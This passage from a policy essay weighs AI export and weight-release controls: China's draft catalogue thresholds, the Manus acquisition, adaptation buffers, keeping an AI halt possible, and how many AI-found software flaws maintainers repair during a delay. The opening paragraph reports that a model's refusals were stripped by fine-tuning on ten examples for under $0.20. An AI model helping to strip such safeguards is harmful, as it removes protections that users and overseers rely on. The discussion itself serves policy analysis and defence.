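Gomes also notes that restriction would not fix another weakness. Researchers removed a model's refusals with as few as ten training examples and less than $0.20, both on downloaded weights and through OpenAI's own retraining service. This is a fair warning about hosted retraining, but OpenAI can screen the examples or close the service, while a developer has no such control over weights that have been downloaded.

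Gomes proposes letting the weights circulate and putting the safeguards in the chips, which would record or limit what runs on them, under an international body loosely similar to the one that inspects nuclear plants. Replacing the chips already in use would take years. A cheaper idea in the same paper is to pair any restriction with subsidised access to a monitored cloud service, so that a university in Nairobi, for example, could still use a model it was barred from downloading. Restrictions could also exempt small models. A model with 8 billion weights takes up 8 gigabytes at one byte each and runs on a good laptop, while K3 takes up 350 times as much, and most of the institutions Gomes has in mind couldn't run it. But developers often train small models on the answers of large ones, so restricting the largest would eventually affect poorer countries too.

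### China's draft export rules

On 16 October 2026 China's Ministry of Commerce and science ministry proposed adding 40 technologies to the catalogue of those that companies may not export, or may export only with a licence (Announcement No. 48; 商务部, 2026). Twenty-three of them concern AI models, agents, computing clusters and information processing, and the rest concern medicine and solar power. China tends to list technologies in which it is strong. CSET's *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export* (2025) interprets the earlier addition of lithium battery manufacturing as a sign that China was confident it led the world in that technology.

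Rong (荣, 2026), in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, an article for the magazine Nanfengchuang, sets out the thresholds. The core technology of a large model needs a licence if the model meets any one of these conditions:

- training took at least 10^26 operations
- it has at least 2 trillion parameters, which are roughly its weights
- it ranks among the ten most capable in the world

The draft also restricts models trained on data that China classes as "important", and bans the export of those trained on its more sensitive "core" data. Separate limits cover agent systems that can coordinate at least 60 agents at once and those that can choose accurately among at least 200 outside tools. AI for writing malicious code is on the banned list, and AI for finding software flaws needs a licence.

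The first condition uses the same threshold as President Biden's in 2023 and has the same faults. The ranking adjusts itself, because a model is no longer controlled once ten better ones exist. This avoids the problem the United States had in the 1990s, when officials had to keep raising a fixed limit on fast computers. However, ranking lists disagree, and a developer can't be sure in advance where its model will rank.

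The draft's exceptions suggest that it would not end China's open releases, although the thresholds alone would suggest that it would, since Kimi K3, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max and Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 all have more than 2 trillion parameters. *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》* (Xie and Huang [谢 and 黄], 2026), a report for the state news agency Xinhua, gives the ministry's explanation of how it would treat different kinds of export.

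| What the developer does with a restricted model | Treatment in the draft |
|---|---|
| Sells access over the internet | Not covered |
| Puts a light version on users' own devices | Not covered |
| Publishes it | Automatic licence or similar |
| Runs it on its own cloud abroad | Automatic licence possible |
| Installs it on a foreign customer's machines | Licence |

The rules do not cover technology that is already public. Rong notes that this exemption covers DeepSeek V4-Pro, which has too few parameters for the second test but ranks in the top ten, while the closed ERNIE 5.0 does not qualify for it.

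The result is similar to the American AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025. A Chinese company would have to apply for a licence to install an unpublished model for one German bank, but it could publish the same model worldwide almost as soon as it filed the form. Both governments wanted to control valuable models, but because they valued open publication, they still let companies share models in the way that spreads them most widely.

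The draft meets some tests of a measured control better than the June order does. It gives numbers that developers can mostly check, and the public had until 15 November to comment. In CCTV News's *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (央视新闻, 2026), a ministry spokesperson promised to take outdated technologies off the list. The reasons he gave include the risk that "non-state actors" could use AI-written malicious code against critical systems. If that is the main fear, a nearly automatic licence for publishing models is an odd response, because published weights are the easiest for such actors to get.

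Exporters must already register before they transfer ownership of a listed technology abroad, license it for use abroad, or let a foreign owner take control of it. They must name the recipient, country, purpose and expected price. This duty began on the day of the announcement and lasts until the revised catalogue takes effect. China Money Network's *China Proposes New Export Controls on AI Technology Amid US Trade Truce* (2026) quotes the consultant Leonhard Xu, who stressed that the duty covers exports already under way but that a control is usually not a ban.

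Chinese developers kept publishing. EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026) reports that Z.ai released its weights within a week of the announcement. Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November. That model is presumably also over the 2 trillion limit, since it shares a base with K3. The announcement doesn't list open publication among the events that require registration, although an open licence lets people abroad use the technology.

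The draft would change little at first, but it would give Beijing a way to block publication. Once publication needs a licence, officials can stop granting it automatically without needing a new power. They might also decide that a general model with strong hacking abilities counts as a tool for writing malicious code, which would move it from the restricted list to the banned one. Officials stretched an existing rule in much the same way to issue the June order.

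### Manus and the people who build models

Beijing had already acted to stop AI technology from leaving by another route, the sale of a company to a foreign buyer. Manus, a start-up founded by Chinese engineers, became famous in spring 2025 for an AI agent that could carry out tasks on a computer. That summer it moved its headquarters and core staff to Singapore, and in December Meta announced it would buy the company for $2 billion to $2.5 billion. Rong reports that several Chinese ministries began investigating within two weeks. In April 2026 the Chinese office that reviews foreign investment prohibited the purchase and told the parties to undo it, and in August Manus said it was independent again.

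Manus's asset was its know-how, since it had built its agent on other companies' models, including Anthropic's Claude. A government can reverse the sale of a company, unlike the publication of a file, but China prohibited this deal only after it had stood for about four months, and Meta's engineers will still know whatever they learned in that time. The prohibition has a clearer effect on future start-ups, because a founder who hopes to sell to an American company now has a reason to leave China before building anything. That would harm China more than the sale of one finished product.

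In early 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese authorities had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid travelling to the United States, partly for fear that they would reveal confidential information. Such limits address tacit knowledge, which people carry in their heads and rules about files can't control. But they also keep Chinese researchers away from conferences where they would learn, and some of the best may decide to emigrate while they can.

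### If the Chinese downloads stopped

Chinese open-weight models are the main way frontier abilities reach people whom American companies won't serve. If the Chinese government closed that route, American restrictions would seem to work much better even though American policy hadn't changed. In early December the best American open-weight model was about twelve weeks behind the best Chinese one. People who depend on downloads would wait about that much longer if they had only American models, assuming American developers didn't change their plans.

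The gain would come slowly, because Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights are already public and nobody can withdraw them. A criminal group would keep the models it has and fall behind only as closed models improved. Chinese intelligence agencies would lose nothing, since they could still use whatever Chinese companies stopped publishing. Those hurt most would include the allies and poorer countries that had been counting on Chinese weights in case the United States cut them off.

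American limits on chip sales may slow Chinese models while also giving their developers a reason to publish the weights. A developer that is short of chips can't serve customers all over the world from its own data centres, but if it publishes the weights, foreign users supply the chips themselves. Orders like the one in June add to the incentive by sending foreign customers to look for a model that nobody can switch off. These are guesses about motives, and Chinese companies also publish to attract staff and attention. But if they are right, adding up the delay from each American control could overstate the total, because a control on chips may shorten the delay from a control on access.

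By the same reasoning, Beijing might change its mind if a Chinese company had enough chips to host its best model and a clear lead to protect, since that company would have the same commercial reasons for secrecy as OpenAI. A serious attack on Chinese systems using a Chinese model could change Beijing's mind sooner. Washington can probably best influence the decision by discussing it with Beijing, and the two governments agreed to begin discussions on AI after President Xi's visit to the United States in the autumn. In October, the trade analyst Wendy Cutler warned that the United States might instead respond to the draft with new restrictions.

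## What to do with the time a control buys

A control usually delays an AI capability rather than stopping it, and defenders can waste the delay. Suppose defenders need 24 months to protect their systems against a new kind of attack, and a control keeps the capability from attackers for six months. If defenders wait until attackers have it to start work, they are still vulnerable for 24 months, just later. If they start on the first day of the delay, they are vulnerable for only 18.

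People who accept this still disagree about whether governments should focus mainly on lengthening the delay or on the work defenders do during it.

### Holding a capability back

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang oppose a secret national AI project but still want governments to keep dangerous AI away from terrorists. Toner explains that they would track advanced chips, guard the weights of models that people could misuse, and build safeguards into the models. As Toner reads them, they want to prevent access indefinitely, not just for a year or two.

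The philosopher Nick Bostrom made a more general argument in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He imagines that physicists had found an easy way to make a nuclear bomb with only an electric current, some metal and two sheets of glass. Among billions of people, a few would want to destroy a city, so stopping nearly all of them would not be enough. Bostrom thinks such a world would need extremely effective policing, and he describes one version in which everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones. He also discusses the risk of tyranny.

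Bostrom also makes a milder recommendation to slow down dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones. This only requires the protection to arrive before the danger, so a control that eventually fails could still be useful if it lasts until then.

Even a leaky control can greatly reduce the risk of a disaster. Suppose 200 people would use a model to attempt mass murder, and each has a 1% chance of succeeding in a given year. The chance that at least one succeeds that year is 87%. If a control keeps the model from 180 of them, the chance falls to 18%, even though the other 20 still have it.

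A leaky control gains time only if the leak stays small. A single theft of model weights can become a large leak because the thief can copy them, which nobody can do with a smuggled chip. Leaky controls therefore make more sense for chips, laboratory materials and hosted accounts than for weights.

A control may also be worth having when the most dangerous actor already has a substitute. Commey considers a state that has its own equivalent model, so withholding an American one doesn't hinder the state but does deprive defenders of a tool. Suppose that publishing the American model would prevent $50 million of harm a year and bring $20 million of other benefits, but would let unskilled attackers do $40 million more damage. Publication would then gain $30 million a year. Commey compares this with the one-time loss from being unable to recall the model, multiplied by a discount rate of 35%.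 If that loss is $100 million, it comes to $35 million a year and withholding the model is slightly better, but if it is $80 million, it comes to $28 million a year and publishing is slightly better.

### Preparing for it to spread

*AI as Normal Technology*, by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), rejects nonproliferation mainly because it is brittle. A country that relies on keeping AI away from dangerous people has little protection left once someone leaks a model or an adversary learns to train one. Restriction also leaves fewer companies in the market. If thousands of products run on the same model, an attacker who finds one weakness can use it against all of them, as people who wrote computer worms did with Microsoft Windows in the 2000s.

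Narayanan and Kapoor prefer resilience. Many of their proposals would be useful however AI develops, including early warning systems, whistleblower protection and more technical experts in government. Others, such as encouraging open models, are riskier. They admit that these could make a superintelligent AI harder to control, but still cautiously recommend them. The dispute is therefore partly about whether such an AI is likely, which evidence about hackers can't settle.

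In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) argue that controlling which systems people build gets harder as the number of developers grows. They suggest finding ways to avoid a harmful use, defend against it and remedy the damage. A hospital worried about cyberattacks might want the police to pursue ransom gangs, but it also needs up-to-date software and backups that let it keep treating patients after an attack.

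Resilience is hard to build because many people have to act. In their 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that it needs money from Congress, cooperation between agencies, and action by schools, hospitals and power companies. By contrast, a president can restrict an AI company with one order, and voters may enjoy seeing the company bear the burden of the risks it creates. Governments therefore have a reason to choose restriction even when resilience would work better.

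The essay accepts some restrictions but sets a higher standard for extraordinary ones. A restriction is more extraordinary if it responds to harm that hasn't happened, burdens people who aren't responsible for the harm, or bypasses the normal lawmaking process. Testing before release scores fairly low on these criteria, while the June order against Anthropic scores high on all three.

Kapoor and Narayanan also point out that defenders have coped with powerful tools before. Fuzzers, programs that feed software unusual input until something breaks, have long found flaws at a rate no person could match. Anyone could download them, and they became mainly defensive tools. This is a good precedent for finding flaws, but a less reassuring one for AI if people can't repair the flaws as fast as the models find them.

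### Toner's adaptation buffer

Toner calls the time between a capability first appearing and becoming widespread an "adaptation buffer". In that time, people know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare. Toner therefore supports modest delays, including the current practice of keeping the newest models private for a while, but opposes trying to hold a capability back forever.

A government can give defenders more time by delaying the wide spread of a capability or by supporting research that predicts the capability earlier. If better tests provide a warning four months sooner, defenders gain as much time as they would from a four-month control, and nobody loses access. But people tend to ignore a forecast until something frightening happens, whereas a control takes effect whether or not they believe in the danger.

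Toner would use the time for large projects, such as training the operators of power grids and water systems and planning how the economy would recover from a major attack. Some of these projects would take longer than any recent gap between closed and open-weight models. Toner admits that the strategy could fail if several dangers arrive within a few years, or if someone discovers a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking. The strategy also isn't meant to deal with AI systems that escape human control.

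For hacking, the approach is more convincing than indefinite nonproliferation, because open-weight models have been catching up within months. But somebody has to be responsible for the preparation. If a company delays a release by four months and power grid operators don't know about it, the delay doesn't help them prepare.

### Keeping the option to stop

In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) worries that governments might one day decide to stop the development of more powerful AI when they no longer can. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has called for an international halt, but the paper asks governments only to keep a halt possible.

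The halt Barnett describes would ban training runs above a certain size. Governments would move large groups of AI chips into monitored data centres, restrict research that makes smaller runs more powerful, and let rival states check that everyone complied. People could keep using existing models that weren't catastrophically dangerous.

Several developments could make this impossible. Chips might spread to so many places that nobody could find enough of them, or developers might learn to train a model across many small sites. Better algorithms could also bring a dangerous model below the size limit. Barnett cites estimates that the computing needed for a given ability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. At those rates, the computing needed would fall to a thousandth in between 20 months and a little over six years.

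The hardest case is a dangerous model that already exists. A few chips might be enough to run it, so inspectors would have to look for far smaller machines. Deleting it wouldn't solve the problem, because training leaves copies on many chips and no developer can prove to a rival that it has destroyed them all.

Political changes could also close the window. Voters may come to depend on AI, companies may lobby against limits, and a war between the United States and China would end any hope of mutual inspection. Barnett thinks governments could reverse some of these developments, such as a company's influence or a state's refusal to allow inspectors. Better algorithms and the release of a dangerous model are almost impossible to reverse.

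Barnett has five proposals for keeping the option open:

- find out where AI chips are, and require new ones to report their location
- keep chip manufacturing in a few places
- develop ways to tell whether a chip is training a model or running one
- make developers report their models' abilities and serious incidents
- start sharing information with rival states, especially between the United States and China

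Reporting duties should be the easiest to agree on, since Narayanan and Kapoor also want more transparency and protection for whistleblowers. The proposals on chips are more divisive. Barnett would discourage chip sales to small buyers and have them rent computing from large cloud companies instead, which would make chips easier to count. But this would also give those companies, and the governments that can order them to act, more of the power that Narayanan and Kapoor want to spread out. Foreign customers who lost access to Anthropic's models in June have reason to be wary of renting computing instead of owning chips.

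Narayanan and Kapoor argue that there is no sound basis for estimating the probability that governments will need to stop AI, because there is no set of similar past events from which to calculate it. If they are right, multiplying that probability by the benefit of being able to stop AI can't settle this. Barnett's argument for acting early doesn't need an exact number, but it has a related weakness. Its premise, that nobody can see the point of no return, would be just as good a reason for another control next year, and another the year after. The case is strongest for measures that are cheap and mainly gather information, such as counting chips, and weaker for limits on who may own chips.

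### How much gets repaired in six months

Cyber defence offers a rare chance to measure what people do with a delay. Anthropic (2026) publishes a running count of the flaws its models find in open-source software, much of which volunteers maintain. By 2 November 2026 it had reported 5,087 flaws to maintainers, who had released repairs for 629. On 22 May the figures were 1,596 and 97, according to a message on a mailing list hosted by Openwall (2026). Maintainers therefore repaired 532 flaws between those dates, or roughly 100 a month.

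Suppose that a government or company holds back a model for d months, that defenders know of N flaws at the start, and that they repair r of them each month. The share they repair before the model spreads is:

r × d / N, up to a maximum of 100%

At 100 repairs a month, a six-month delay leaves time to fix 12% of 5,000 known flaws. The table shows how that share changes with the length of the delay and the speed of repair.

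| Repairs a month | Held for 1 month | Held for 6 months | Held for 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2% | 12% | 24% |
| 400 | 8% | 48% | 96% |
| 3,000 | 60% | 100% | 100% |

The bottom row is more realistic than it looks. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), companies that used its security tool on their own code patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks, or about 3,000 a month. Companies can assign staff to repair their own code, whereas volunteers have to do it in their spare time. The companies' flaws may also have been easier to repair.

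Doubling the delay and doubling the repair rate have the same effect in this formula, but the repair rate is probably easier to change, because American officials can't make a Chinese developer wait another six months. If a repair takes an engineer two days, going from 100 to 400 repairs a month would take about 30 more engineers. At $200,000 a year each, they would cost around $3 million for six months. This estimate is optimistic, because an outsider needs time to learn unfamiliar code and a maintainer still has to approve the change. But $3 million is tiny compared with the revenue a company may lose by holding back its best model.

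The actual gap was close to the six months in the example. Defenders first got Mythos on 7 April, and the weights of a comparable model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, came out on 4 November. By 2 November, maintainers had repaired about 12% of the flaws Anthropic had reported to them, and the number of reported but unrepaired flaws had grown from about 1,500 in May to almost 4,500.

These figures may make the defenders look slower than they were. Anthropic sent 3,225 of its reports without an independent check, sometimes at the maintainers' request, and some were surely false alarms. If half of these unchecked reports were false alarms, the share repaired would be 18%. Cornelißen (2026) also points out in *Glasswing* that the count leaves out flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco found and quietly repaired in their own products. Mozilla alone repaired 271 in one version of its Firefox browser.

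VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) gives a lower count. VulnCheck, which sells data on software flaws, found only 217 marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger, 15 more than in early September. At that pace, maintainers would repair only about 1% of 5,000 flaws in six months. Cornelißen explains that the larger figure of 629 includes every flaw for which maintainers have released a repair, whether or not they answered the report. It is therefore the better measure here, though outsiders can't yet check most of it. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) says that the company publishes a digital fingerprint of each finding so that others can later confirm it hasn't changed the details.

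Defenders could do better by repairing the worst flaws first. If half of the 5,000 flaws were serious, 600 repairs would then fix 24% of the serious ones. But defenders need to know which flaws are serious. In a comparison Cornelißen mentions, Claude rated 91.5% of a group of flaws as high or critical, while maintainers rated 51.3% that highly. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, decided that 19 of 34 published reports from Anthropic's scanner described no vulnerability.

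Users also need time to install each repair. If that takes two months, only repairs released in the first four months of a six-month delay are installed before it ends, and the share falls from 12% to 8%. Waiting to install repairs is also becoming more dangerous. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) reports Anil Madhavapeddy's argument that AI agents can turn public clues about a flaw into a working attack. A published repair is one such clue, since it shows which lines of code were wrong.

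Finding more flaws would do little about any of this. Some maintainers have asked Anthropic to slow down its reports because they need more time to design repairs. *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes a pilot in which GitHub and Microsoft reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked reports for six projects. Cornelißen's own, much smaller project checks every finding before reporting it, and maintainers have repaired 80% of its 120 findings. SecurityWeek reports that Anthropic has also set aside $35 million in Claude credits for organisations that help maintainers, but credits don't pay for a volunteer's time.

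The evidence supports Kapoor and Narayanan's view that preparation is neglected, but it weakens the comparison with fuzzers. When a model can find flaws much faster than people can repair them, defenders may be worse off for a while even if they have the model first. A short delay helps because every repair closes one way in, but it doesn't guarantee that the repairs will be made. At the current rate, even the 30 days of early government access under the June review system would be enough to repair only about 2% of 5,000 flaws.

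### Why months buy less in biology

Defences against a new disease usually take much longer to develop than a software fix. The first COVID-19 vaccine approved by a Western regulator took almost eleven months from the publication of the virus's genome, which was exceptionally fast. It relied on years of earlier research, and producing enough for most of the world took much longer. Researchers have worked for decades on a flu vaccine that would protect against every strain.

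Some defences also give little protection until they are finished. A half-developed vaccine protects nobody, whereas repairing half of a program's flaws leaves attackers fewer ways in. If a defence takes five years to develop, a six-month control covers only a tenth of that time.

Some biological defences are quicker to put in place. Toner suggests stockpiling protective equipment and improving the systems that detect outbreaks, and a government could make real progress on both within a year. Companies that make synthetic DNA can also check orders for dangerous sequences. Kapoor and Narayanan favour such screening because an attacker needs materials, equipment and practical skill as well as information from a model. These physical and practical requirements can't be copied in seconds as model weights can, so controls on them should weaken more slowly. Screening would also work against an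 attacker who had never used AI.

Slow defences can be a reason to delay a model for longer. Suppose that wide access to a model would add one percentage point a year to the chance of a pandemic that kills 10 million people. A six-month delay would then save 50,000 lives on average, provided that it didn't slow work on vaccines. The probability is invented, and nobody has a good estimate of the real one. Still, the example shows why someone could reasonably want to restrict a model that helps make pathogens for longer than one that finds software flaws.

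Officials may treat such a restriction as a substitute for preparation. Toner wrote in 2025 that models were already close to helping novices create known pathogens, so preparation did not need to wait for a more powerful model. A vaccine programme that begins on the day a company withholds a model will probably finish long after another company has published a similar model.

### A checklist for a proposed control

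Anyone who proposes a control should be able to fill in the table below. The right-hand column gives possible answers for an invented case in which the US government wants to stop a developer from publishing the weights of a model that is unusually good at hacking.

| Item | What the proposer should say | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Object | Exactly what the control holds back | The weights of this model; people may still use it online |
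| Actor | Who would have to wait, and who would not | Individuals and most criminal groups; not states with their own models |
| Expected delay | How much later those people would get the capability | About four months, when a foreign developer will probably publish an equal model |
| Planned use of the time | Who will do what, and by when | 50 paid engineers repair the 2,000 most serious known flaws within four months |
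| Cost | What honest users and the developer lose | Small security teams can't run the model privately, and the developer loses business |
| Legal authority | Which law covers the control, and who can check the reasons | A statute written for the purpose, with a court ruling within weeks |
| Expiry | The date or event that ends it | Six months, or the publication of an equal model if that comes sooner |

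The expected delay will be the least certain answer, so the proposer should give a range and explain it. Commey recommends listing each group's other routes to the capability, including those open to defenders. A control that delays criminals by four months and hospitals by a year needs a much better justification than one that delays only criminals.

A plan for using the time should be specific enough that people can tell whether it has failed. Commey suggests tying a head start for defenders to milestones, such as tested patches and protected systems. He also suggests reviewing the decision if foreign weights appear, if running a model becomes much cheaper or if the promised protection doesn't arrive.

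Suppose that engineers have repaired only 300 of 2,000 flaws when a six-month control is due to expire. Letting it expire would give attackers a better tool while most of the flaws remained. But at the same rate, another six months would bring the total repaired to only 600. Officials who want an extension should therefore have to show how they will speed up the repairs.
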